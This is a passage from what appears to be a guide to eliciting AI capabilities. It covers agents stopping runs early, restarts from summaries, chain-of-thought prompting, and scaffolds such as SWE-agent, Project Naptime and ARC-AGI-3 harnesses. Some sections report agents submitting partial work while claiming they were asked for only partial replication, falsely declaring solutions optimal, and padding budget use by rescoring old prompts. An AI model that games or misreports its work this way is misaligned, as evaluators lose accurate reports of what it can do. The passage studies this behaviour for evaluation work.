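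In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), by contrast, 79% of the unresolved runs hit the 90-minute limit while the agent was still working. An evaluator should therefore sort failed runs by how they ended before deciding what to change. More time might help the agents that ran out of it, but those that stopped on their own need different instructions or a different program around them.

Agents have been ending runs early since at least 2025. When *PaperBench* (2025) asked agents to replicate AI research papers, most of the models deliberately submitted early, often claiming that they had been asked for only a partial replication. *PaperBench* then added a version without the submission tool, so that agents had to work for the full time. In one *SkillHorizon* (2026) run, an agent submitted its final answer after completing 11 of 81 required pages and using a tenth of its permitted tool calls.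 When asked to confirm, it submitted again without doing any more work.

Forcing an agent to continue doesn't guarantee that it will do better. *Back to Basics* (2026) tested this with a web agent that had learned from short exercises and ended longer tasks too early. After retraining without the final "done" step of each exercise, the agent usually used its whole budget of 40 actions. Its success rate fell from 39.2% to 34.4% on one set of tasks and rose from 20.3% to 22.5% on another, but neither change was statistically significant. The agent seems to have lacked the ability to combine short steps into a whole task.

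Kang and colleagues studied continuation in much greater detail, using 41 tasks in which agents must exploit known software flaws. Automatic checks tested for up to 16 capabilities per task. They ran two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with a limit of 2,000 turns. When the agents could end their own runs, stop responses ended 96.7% of DeepSeek's runs and 92.7% of MiMo's before the budget ran out.

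In a separate set of runs, the program answered each stop response with a request to continue and replaced the conversation with a summary when it grew too long. The average number of capabilities rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo, though the MiMo figures come from one run per task. Of the 116 DeepSeek runs that continued after a stop response, 53 achieved at least one more capability, as did 22 of MiMo's 41.

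Most of the progress came early. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Over the same period, the share of turns that were stop responses rose from 1% to 42%. After several stop responses close together, DeepSeek made no further gains in the same context (the conversation history the model was working from) in 96.1% of cases, and MiMo made none in 99.6%.

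An evaluator who saw only these figures might reasonably end a run at the first cluster of stop responses. Kang and colleagues instead used the cluster as a signal to start a new context from a summary, while keeping the agent's files. They also had the summary record any claim that a capability was impossible as unproven. This raised the number of capabilities further:

| Model and tasks | Agent ends the run | Continuation | Continuation with restarts at clusters |
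|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, all 41 tasks | 3.07 | 4.90 | 5.62 |
| MiMo, all 41 tasks | 3.02 | 5.39 | – |
| DeepSeek, 21 tasks | 3.51 | 5.95 | 6.65 |
| MiMo, 21 tasks | 4.10 | 6.38 | 7.62 |

The 21 tasks are those on which a stronger model had already reached the highest capability. On these tasks, a DeepSeek run cost an average of $0.21 when the agent could end it, $3.36 with continuation, and $2.82 with restarts at clusters. The restarts also produced more than plain continuation.

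### Restarting after a local plateau

Restarts can help partly because a long conversation contains the agent's earlier conclusions as well as its findings. Kang and colleagues found summaries that called some capability impossible in 83% of DeepSeek's continued runs and 49% of MiMo's. After restarting from such a summary, DeepSeek took 66 turns on average to produce its next stop response, compared with 116 after other summaries. Agents achieved a capability less often if they had judged it impossible, but they still achieved it in 61 cases. These figures don't prove that the judgements caused the early stopping, because agents are also more likely to give up on tasks that are too hard for them.

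Outside cybersecurity, *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which several agents tried to speed up a program for graphics chips. The last improvement came at 231 million tokens. The agents then repeatedly declared their solutions optimal, and the run continued to a billion tokens with almost no new experiments. Of the last 1,500 sessions, 98% contained no tool calls. The software running the agents restarted them, but each restart resumed the conversation in which the agent had decided to stop.

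Zhang and colleagues therefore built a system in which every agent starts with a fresh context. The surrounding program stores solutions and test results and gives each agent only what it needs for its next experiment. The record separates ideas that ran without improving the score from ideas whose code crashed, so that a crash doesn't count as evidence against an idea. With the full budget, this system beat three existing ones on every task tested, although most comparisons used a single run per method. On four software tasks, it trailed the best competitor at 175 million tokens but led at 700 million, so a team comparing the systems only at the smaller budget would have picked one that did worse at the larger budget.

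In experiments with a different kind of task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write instructions that would make a second model generate poems a hidden judge liked. It could request only a limited number of scores from the judge. The experimenters told the agent that high scores were possible and gave it general advice on how to search. When it tried to submit, they replaced it with a new agent, which received the previous agent's best instructions, a summary and all the earlier results. Together, these changes roughly doubled the final score at every budget. With 10,000 scores available, the runs also lasted much longer before stopping and gained more from each score they used.

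Simply insisting on more work was less effective. In one version, the program told the agent to work harder after each submission. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually claimed that it had run out of useful ideas, with more than half of the budget unused on average. In another version, the agent could finish only after using 95% of its budget, and it used much of the remainder to rescore old instructions. An evaluator who checked only budget use would have thought this run was thorough.

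The doubling comes from comparing runs that were allowed the same number of scores from the judge, but not the same amount of computation. With 1,000 scores available, agents that periodically started afresh used about 2.4 times as many tokens as those that didn't. High scores were also possible in these tasks, whereas an evaluator testing for a dangerous capability often doesn't know whether the task can be done at all. If it can't, encouraging the agent to continue only wastes compute.

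A fresh context also has to keep the useful work. On the 21 tasks, a single DeepSeek run that ended at the model's own stop response covered 22% of the capabilities on average, and three such runs combined covered only 25%. One continued run covered 37%, but cost much more than the three short runs together. When Kang and colleagues cleared the history without a summary and kept only the code that had already earned credit, DeepSeek did worse than with plain continuation. Restarting too often can also hurt. When they made the program summarise the conversation at a shorter length, the number of capabilities covered by the method that restarts at clusters fell from 6.65 to 5.49, possibly because complex work needs a long uninterrupted stretch.

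A local plateau is therefore a good reason to restart, but not to end the run. Evaluators can use the two-level rule from the search over configurations here. After a cluster of stop responses or a long stretch without progress, they start a new context that keeps the files and test results. They end the run only when several new contexts in a row have added nothing or the budget runs out. Evaluators still have to judge how many contexts to allow. DeepSeek's runs with restarts at clusters of stop responses were still gaining capabilities late in their 2,000 turns, so even the best scores in these experiments are lower bounds.

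## Chain-of-thought prompting as a sudden gain

Until 2022, people who wanted a better score from a language model without fine-tuning it mostly reworded the prompt, changed the examples in it, or switched to a larger model. Each example was a question followed by its answer, and the model then answered a new question in the same form. This is called few-shot prompting, and a prompt with no examples is called zero-shot.

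On some tasks these choices had a large effect. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which reordering the examples changed the score of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, from 54% to 93% on a test of sentiment in film reviews. Evaluators therefore had good reason to keep adjusting their prompts, but doing so helped much less on arithmetic problems with several steps.

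Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested prompt changes on two sets of school word problems, MultiArith and the harder GSM8K. They used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Changing the phrase that requested the answer raised its MultiArith score from 17.7% to 22.7%. Two solved examples raised the score to 33.7%, and eight raised it to 33.8%. On GSM8K, the model scored 15.6% with both two and eight examples. Wei and colleagues found in preliminary tests that going from 8 to 16 examples brought no significant gain either.

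Increasing model size helped less than one might expect. Google's LaMDA scored 5.8% on MultiArith with 420 million parameters and 7.6% with 137 billion. PaLM, a later Google model with 540 billion parameters, reached 42.2% on MultiArith but only 17.9% on GSM8K. Fine-tuning worked better. GPT-3 reached 33% on GSM8K after training on such problems, and 55% with a second model trained to pick out correct solutions. Someone who knew these figures could reasonably have concluded that multi-step arithmetic required extra training.

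### One problem under two prompts

Wei and colleagues illustrate chain-of-thought prompting with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt contains one worked example, about a man with 5 tennis balls who buys two cans of 3. In the direct-answer version, the example gives only the answer, 11, and the model answers the apple problem with 27. In the reasoning version, the example first explains that two cans of 3 make 6 balls, and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then writes that 23 − 20 = 3 apples remain and that 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

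For the tests, one of the researchers wrote out the reasoning for eight examples by hand, without trying to optimise them. Kojima and colleagues then showed that the examples weren't necessary. They put the sentence "Let's think step by step" where the answer would begin, let the model write, and used a second prompt to extract the final answer from its output.

| Model | Task | Change to the prompt | Before, % | After, % |
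|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | GSM8K | reasoning added to eight examples | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | reasoning added to eight examples | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Codex (OpenAI's model for code) | GSM8K | reasoning added to eight examples | 19.7 | 63.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | one sentence added | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | one sentence added | 10.4 | 40.7 |
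| PaLM 540B | MultiArith | one sentence added | 25.5 | 66.1 |

PaLM's 56.9% was slightly better than the fine-tuned GPT-3 with its second model, and it took eight examples instead of a training set.

Reasoning prompts also changed what larger models seemed to be worth. These are LaMDA's scores on MultiArith, from Wei and colleagues:

| Parameters | 420 million | 2 billion | 8 billion | 68 billion | 137 billion |
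|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-answer examples, % | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| Reasoning examples, % | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 32.4 | 44.9 |

When models answered directly, making the model over 300 times larger raised the score by less than 2 points. The larger models were much better at these problems, but prompting for direct answers didn't reveal the improvement.

Similar gains appeared on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks that Suzgun and colleagues put together in 2022. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) reviewed published comparisons and found that reasoning prompts improved performance on BIG-Bench Hard more than on any other dataset they hadn't already classed as mathematics, logic or symbol manipulation. Most of its problems need one of these anyway. A navigation task, for instance, depends on counting steps. Kojima and colleagues tested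 reasoning prompts on two tasks from BIG-bench, the larger collection from which BIG-Bench Hard was drawn. Text-davinci-002 rose from 31.3%, about what guessing would give, to 52.4% on tracking three objects as people swap them, and from 49.3% to 67.5% on working out dates.

Not every large rise in these experiments came from reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the score was 12.7% for direct answers and 54.8% with the added sentence. A different phrase for requesting the answer raised the direct-answer score to 54.3%, presumably because the original phrase had produced answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't use.

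### The same search under a patience rule

Kojima and colleagues tested enough prompts on MultiArith to replay the discovery of chain-of-thought prompting as an elicitation search. All the scores below are theirs, for text-davinci-002, but the order of the prompts is invented.

| Attempt | Prompt | Score, % | Best so far, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question only | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| 2 | Different phrase requesting the answer | 22.7 | 22.7 |
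| 3 | Two direct-answer examples | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 4 | Eight direct-answer examples | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| 5 | "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8 | 33.8 |
| 6 | Remark about a good restaurant | 17.5 | 33.8 |
| 7 | Instruction to count a letter in the question | 16.7 | 33.8 |
| 8 | "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5 | 33.8 |
| 9 | Remark about the weather | 13.1 | 33.8 |
| 10 | Remark that the earth is round | 9.3 | 33.8 |
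| 11 | "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| 12 | Eight reasoning examples | 93.0 | 93.0 |

With a patience of 5 and a minimum improvement of 2 points, the rule triggers a stop at attempt 8, and attempts 9 and 10 seem to confirm the plateau. However, the plateau applies only to direct-answer prompts, and the model could already score 93% with a different kind of prompt.

Kojima and colleagues included sentences like those in attempts 5 to 10 to check whether just any added text would help. A serious evaluator would have spent those attempts on better examples and clearer instructions. That might have added a few points, but it probably wouldn't have come close to 78.7%, since quadrupling the number of examples had added 0.1 points.

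Finding the gain took very little skill once someone tried something other than direct-answer prompts. Kojima and colleagues tested nine sentences that encouraged reasoning, and even the weakest scored 45.7%, well above the best direct-answer prompt. A two-level rule would have sent the evaluator to another method family around attempt 5, but it would have helped only if the list of families included reasoning prompts, and few evaluators would have listed them in 2021.

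Reasoning prompts then reached a plateau too. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes APE, a program that searches for better prompts, and reports that APE's best replacement for the step-by-step sentence raised MultiArith from 78.7% to 82.0% and GSM8K from 40.7% to 43.0%. Self-consistency produced a much larger gain. In this method, the model writes many chains of thought for the same problem and the evaluator takes the most common answer. With the step-by-step sentence, it raised PaLM 540B from 43.0% to 70.1% on GSM8K. An evaluator who kept rewording the sentence could therefore have missed another 27 points within months of the first jump.

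Whether a method family looks exhausted can also depend on who is searching it. Wei and colleagues tried to write reasoning examples to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them failed despite their best efforts, but a third wrote a prompt that got the model to do the task perfectly.

### Why rewording could not produce the gain

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many dependent steps of calculation can go into any one token. If the answer has to come first, the model must do both the subtraction and the addition in the apple problem before it writes anything. Rewording the question changes the input to the layers but not the number of layers.

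When the model writes "3 apples remain", the 3 becomes part of the text for the next pass, so the addition can start from it. A longer problem can take more lines. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that constant-depth transformers, the kind of network behind these models, need a chain of thought to solve inherently sequential problems.

Wei and colleagues tested some simpler explanations on LaMDA 137B, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K with direct answers and 14.3% with reasoning. To test whether the model only needed to produce more tokens before answering, they had it write a row of dots first, and it scored 6.4%. The dots are the same whatever the model has worked out, so they can't carry intermediate results forward. To test whether the reasoning merely reminded the model of relevant knowledge, they put the reasoning after the answer in the examples, and the model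 scored 6.1%. It scored 5.4% when it wrote only an equation before the answer, although equations did help on easier problems, where the model could get them directly from the question.

Sprague and colleagues later separated planning a solution from carrying it out. They had models write a plan as a short program or a set of logical statements, and then either answer at once, work through the plan in writing, or give it to software to execute. On many datasets, having a plan explained only part of the gain. Most of it came from working through the steps, and in most cases the software did that better still. A chain of thought is therefore a rather weak substitute for a tool, which is why the multiplication tester's score could rise again once the model could run Python.

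### Limits of model size and task

LaMDA's smaller versions did worse with reasoning examples than without them. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM also did worse on GSM8K, falling from 4.9% to 4.1%, while the 62-billion-parameter version rose from 9.6% to 29.9%. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought. An evaluator who tried reasoning prompts on the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA would have seen its MultiArith score drop from 5.2% to 2.4% and could reasonably have given up on them. An evaluator who then applied that conclusion to the next larger model would have missed a gain of 24 points, so evaluators need to retry a family of methods that failed on one model when they test a stronger one. The model size needed for reasoning prompts to help has since fallen, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, partly because developers now fine-tune models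 to write chains of thought.

The kind of task matters at least as much. Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Reasoning prompts added 14.2 points on average for symbol manipulation, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8% with reasoning and 56.1% without. They also ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

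Reasoning prompts can even lower accuracy. With the added sentence, text-davinci-002 fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on a set of commonsense questions, where it sometimes ended its reasoning by choosing several options at once. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025) reports that chains of thought can reduce performance on tasks where deliberation also makes people perform worse. An evaluator who had tested the method only on commonsense questions would have had no reason to expect a gain of 61 points on MultiArith.

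### What the instruction adds now

Developers have since trained models to write a chain of thought without being asked. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) describes how these "reasoning models" came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model receives a reward when an automatic check confirms its final answer.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested whether "Think step by step" still helps models with built-in reasoning. They asked each of 198 difficult science questions 25 times per prompt. The instruction improved the average accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini by 2.9% and o4-mini by 3.1%, but lowered that of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 by 3.3%. The responses took 20–80% longer. Models without built-in reasoning gained more over a prompt that demanded an immediate answer, with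 gains of 13.5% for Gemini Flash 2.0 and 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. But many of these models reasoned by default when the prompt didn't forbid it.

Worked reasoning examples have done worse than the step-by-step sentence. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K. Mathstral, a model tuned for mathematics, scored 83.8% with only the problem, 86.1% with the sentence added, and at most 74.2% with reasoning examples from the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, gained more from the sentence, rising from 67.3% to 81.4%. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract a model that already reasons well by making it imitate somebody else's style and format. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) also found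 that prompts without examples can do better in mathematics.

These models are well behind the best of 2026, but there is little reason to expect the instruction to help stronger reasoning models more. A model that reasons by default already has this gain, so an evaluator who tries five versions of "think step by step" on it uses up patience on near-identical prompts for something the model already does. The larger risk now is accidentally suppressing the reasoning with an answer-only prompt, a tight output limit, or old reasoning examples that a benchmark still supplies by default.

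Prompting may still produce sudden gains. Training a technique into models closes the gap for that technique but not for undiscovered ones. Holtzman and Tan, in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that nearly every major capability of language models was first unlocked through prompting. This is weak evidence about how many such gains remain, because the claim is about the past and chain of thought is one of their main examples.

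The history is more useful as a guide to where to look for the next gain. Researchers had trained models to write out solution steps since at least 2017. In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell published the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" and showed it working on a simple arithmetic problem, but didn't measure it across a benchmark. When Kojima and colleagues tested it on MultiArith, it reached 72.2%. The idea that ended the plateau had therefore been in print for about a year before anyone measured its effect. Some of the next such idea may also be in print already, among many tricks that do nothing, so a team facing a plateau can search the literature for methods that nobody has scored on its task. The team can also ask what its current configuration prevents the model from doing. Direct-answer prompts prevented it from keeping intermediate results, for example, and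 a model that can write at any length may still be unable to run the program it has written.

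## Agent scaffolds as a sudden gain

A scaffold lets a model run what it has written, see the result and try again. A task from CyberSecEval 2 shows how this helps. The model has to find an input that crashes a small program, which reads four bytes as a number and the next four as the length of a string, then tries to read a string of that length. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, report that GPT-4, given the benchmark's original prompt, answered with four Bs followed by a row of As. The program treats the first four As as a length of about 1.1 billion, finds far fewer characters left, and prints an error instead of crashing. The original prompt allowed only one reply, containing the final input and no reasoning, so GPT-4 could not see the error and try again.

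In Project Naptime, a scaffold by Glazunov and Brand, a model can run its input (action), read the error message (feedback), then calculate a valid length in Python and try again (correction). A scaffold also has to provide memory, because a language model keeps nothing between calls except the text it receives.

### Repairing software on SWE-bench

SWE-bench contains 2,294 problem reports from 12 Python projects. A model solves one by editing the project's code so that hidden tests pass. In the earliest evaluations, a search program found the files that best matched the report, and the model wrote its edit in one reply. With this retrieval method, GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of the tasks and Claude 3 Opus solved 3.8%, the best result at the time.

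Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score to 12.5% without changing its weights. On SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks, they also tested it with an ordinary command line:

| Setup for GPT-4 Turbo | Tasks solved, % | Average cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, one reply | 2.7 | $0.13 |
| Command line | 11.0 | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 18.0 | $1.67 |

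More than half of the gain came from letting the model use a command line. The rest came from commands that Yang and colleagues designed for language models. These show 100 lines of a file at a time, replace a range of lines in one step, and reject any edit that introduces a syntax error. SWE-agent also shortens all but the last five outputs to one line each. When Yang and colleagues kept the full history, the score fell to 15.0%.

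Small design choices had a large effect on scores. One version of SWE-agent had a search tool that showed matches one by one, as a text editor does. It scored 12.0%, worse than a version with no search tool (15.7%), because the agent tended to go through every match. A team that chose this search tool but got everything else right would have scored one percentage point above the plain command line, and might have concluded that special interfaces were not worth building.

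The retrieval scores were not a plateau, because nobody had tried and failed to find a better configuration. Six of the seven people who built SWE-agent had also helped to build SWE-bench, and they had used retrieval as a baseline for what was then a new benchmark.

Yang and colleagues suspected that a larger budget would not help SWE-agent much, since its successful runs tended to finish early. They may have been right, but other scaffolds scored higher. Three months later, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported GPT-4 scores on SWE-bench Lite ranging from 2.7% with an early retrieval scaffold to 28.3% with a scaffold called CodeR. OpenAI identifies the model only as "GPT-4", so differences between versions may account for some of that range.

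OpenAI's post also contains a jump that did not come from a scaffold. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified with the same scaffold, Agentless. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that passed a review in which software developers rejected 68.3% of the tasks they checked, mostly for vague descriptions or unfair tests. A team searching over scaffolds on the original benchmark could therefore have reached a plateau because of faulty tasks, which no scaffold would have fixed.

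### Project Naptime under equal conditions

Project Naptime's twentyfold improvement is the rise from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests. It compares one try per task under the old prompt with ten or more under the new scaffold. The scores are also averages that include partial credit, so 0.05 doesn't mean that GPT-4 Turbo fully exploited 5% of the flaws. Glazunov and Brand ran the old prompt up to 20 times per task as well, which allows a fairer comparison:

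| Tests, all with GPT-4 Turbo | Old prompt, 1 try | Old prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| The same, without an easy unintended solution | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow tests, the scaffold improved the score fivefold at 20 tries. Glazunov and Brand read the answers and saw that every success with the old prompt earned only half credit, for an input of about the right length. They therefore expected the old prompt to level off at around 0.50, even though more tries had raised its score from 0.02 to 0.20.

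The scaffold's gain on the memory corruption tests was much smaller than the announced rise from 0.24 to 0.76. The 0.24 was the previous best score of any model, and GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16. Adding a tool that detects memory errors more reliably doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.32 without any scaffold, so both memory corruption rows in the table include that tool. Some tasks also had an unintended easy solution. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the scaffold added 23 points at 20 tries.

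With one try per task, the scaffold hardly seemed to help on the unrevised memory corruption tests. GPT-4 Turbo gained 4 points, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 0.28 to 0.26. With 20 tries, the two models gained 34 and 25 points, respectively. An evaluator who compared scaffolds on single tries could easily have dropped this scaffold.

The gain also depended on the model. On the buffer overflow tests, with 20 tries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with the old prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand think small models struggle to chain so many tool calls. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only 0.26 at first, but 0.72 after they added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

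Meta's CyberSecEval 2 had concluded from language models' low scores that they were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence in their present state. According to Glazunov and Brand, that conclusion rested on a single prompt per task, so there had been no search that could reach a plateau.

### A jump that was gradual from the inside

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 hacking exercises at high-school level, in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, reported a score of 95%, where earlier teams had reported 29%, 40% and 72%. These figures don't isolate the effect of the scaffold:

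| Team | Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.0 | 24 of 81 (29%) |
| The benchmark's authors | GPT-4 | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| EnIGMA | – | 72 of 100 (72%) |
| Turtayev and colleagues | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | 81 of 85 (95%) |

The last team left out 15 tasks, mostly because they needed websites that no longer worked. EnIGMA's score on the other 85 could have been from 67% to 85%, depending on how many of the 15 it had solved.

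Turtayev and colleagues also tested one model, GPT-4o, under different scaffolds. Their first scaffold allowed ten actions per task, showed the agent only its last five steps, and cut each output to 500 characters. With it, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks on a single try and 43 within ten tries. The improved scaffold allowed 30 turns, showed the agent its full history, and added hacking tools that the agent had previously tried to use and found missing. The agent also wrote down its reasoning before each action, a method called ReAct, and made a plan partway through. With this scaffold, GPT-4o solved 79 tasks within five tries.

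The published papers show a jump from 72% to 95%, but the team saw performance rise steadily over several weeks. The agent still solved at least 73 tasks when the team removed any single feature of the final scaffold. A patience rule would probably have worked well because the gains were frequent. At the end of the search, the team tried to solve the last four tasks with Tree of Thoughts, in which the agent explores several possible actions at each step, but it did no better than the existing scaffold.

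Some of the score may come from memorised answers. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, though seven of those may just have been easy. They suspect the training data included part of the benchmark. Memorised answers would have helped GPT-4o under the old scaffold too, but more turns give an agent more chances to guess.

### One model under two harnesses

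Newer models still depend on their scaffolds, and the clearest recent evidence concerns memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, scored partly on how many actions an agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, calls its scaffolds "harnesses".

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of moves and its own short notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history when it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3%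 to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI was testing its own model, but ARC Prize soon found a similar effect.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for a newer model under two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

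| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, % | Provider Adapter harness, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The widely quoted figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, changing the harness added 35.9 points and lowered the cost from about $26,100 to $17,300, so the gain did not come from spending more.

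Someone who had only the Standard results could have wrongly concluded that the score was approaching a limit. It rose by 4.5 points and then by 3.4 over the two steps from high to maximum effort. If gains had kept shrinking at that rate, all further increases in effort would have added about 10 points in total, for a final score of roughly 73%. This estimate is crude because effort settings are not evenly spaced, but its main error is that it assumes a fixed harness.

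ARC Prize uses a minimal harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, not because it had run out of ideas for a better one. It now plans to publish results from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. Mixing the two causes confusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% under that harness, and this is the right figure for comparing the two models. An evaluator who wants to know the most that Astra can do should use the Provider Adapter results instead.

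### Replaying a patience rule on a real search

The cases so far give scores before and after a change, but little about the attempts in between. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a full search, in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold. At each iteration, the program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies its own failures and adds one feature to its code, and the program tests the result. Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%, with the same underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, throughout.

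The main text shows the best-so-far score only as a plot, so it is not possible to say exactly where patience values of 5, 10 and 20 would have stopped the search. The reported figures do set some limits. To avoid stopping, the best score has to rise by at least δ in every window of k iterations. With δ = 2 points, this gives:

| Patience k | Separate windows in 80 iterations | Smallest total rise that avoids a stop | Would the rule have stopped the search? |
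|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 32 points | Yes, by iteration 80 at the latest |
| 10 | 8 | 16 points | Depends on the spacing of the gains |
| 20 | 4 | 8 points | Depends on the spacing of the gains |

The actual rise was 30 points, so a patience of 5 would certainly have stopped the search at some point, though possibly only after the last gain. The final agent, which beat all its predecessors, descends from an agent made at iteration 56 that had scored lower than its own parent. Any rule that stopped the search by iteration 56 would therefore have missed the last gain.

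A δ of 2 is also too small for this search. The program tested most working agents on 60 tasks, where the standard error is about 6 points. Two standard errors of the difference between two such scores would be about 18 points, or less if both agents were tested on the same tasks. With a δ of 18, only one gain in the search could have counted. On a tuning set this small, a δ large enough to rule out chance gains would also exclude most real ones.

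Luck did inflate the scores in a parallel experiment on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks the program used for the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two simpler versions of the search. In one, the starting agent wrote all the modifications, and the gains soon tapered off. In the other, the program kept only the latest agent, so one bad change made later improvements harder. Both versions used the same model and starting scaffold as the full method but produced worse agents, so a plateau in either would have reflected a limit of the search method.

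An agent's own score can also be a poor guide to what can be built on it, as the dip at iteration 56 shows. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, accounts for this by measuring whole branches of related agents, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

### How often a new scaffold brings a jump

These cases are well known because the gains were large. Researchers who build a scaffold and gain one point have little reason to write a paper about it. Suppose one new scaffold in fifty adds 30 points and the rest add almost nothing. If 200 teams each build a scaffold, about four will have a striking result to publish, and someone who reads only those papers will think jumps are common.

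Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, offer a broader sample. They compared fourteen published techniques, including prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, by estimating how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score with the technique, and reaching that score without it would take compute C′, the *compute-equivalent gain* is

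C′ / C

For example, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better on school mathematics with chain-of-thought prompting than the 540-billion-parameter version did without it. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the gain is about 540/62, or 9. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and several had gains above 20.

The gains varied widely between tasks. On mathematics and factual questions, Toolformer, a model with access to several tools, beat a model trained with 20 times as much compute. Toolformer did not improve significantly at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Davidson and colleagues had enough data to estimate the gain from only one of their main scaffold examples, LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions. With LATS, GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4 at programming, which implies a gain of at least 10, but running LATS took about 80 times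 as much compute.

The survey can't provide a base rate, because its examples come mostly from papers that introduced a successful technique. A base rate would require counting every scaffold that teams tried, including those they abandoned without publishing.

The number of attempts is known for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which made 80 modifications. Since its best score rose by 30 points in total, at most three of them (under 4%) can have raised it by 10 points or more. But the program modified earlier versions step by step, and a completely different kind of scaffold may be more or less likely to produce a gain that large.

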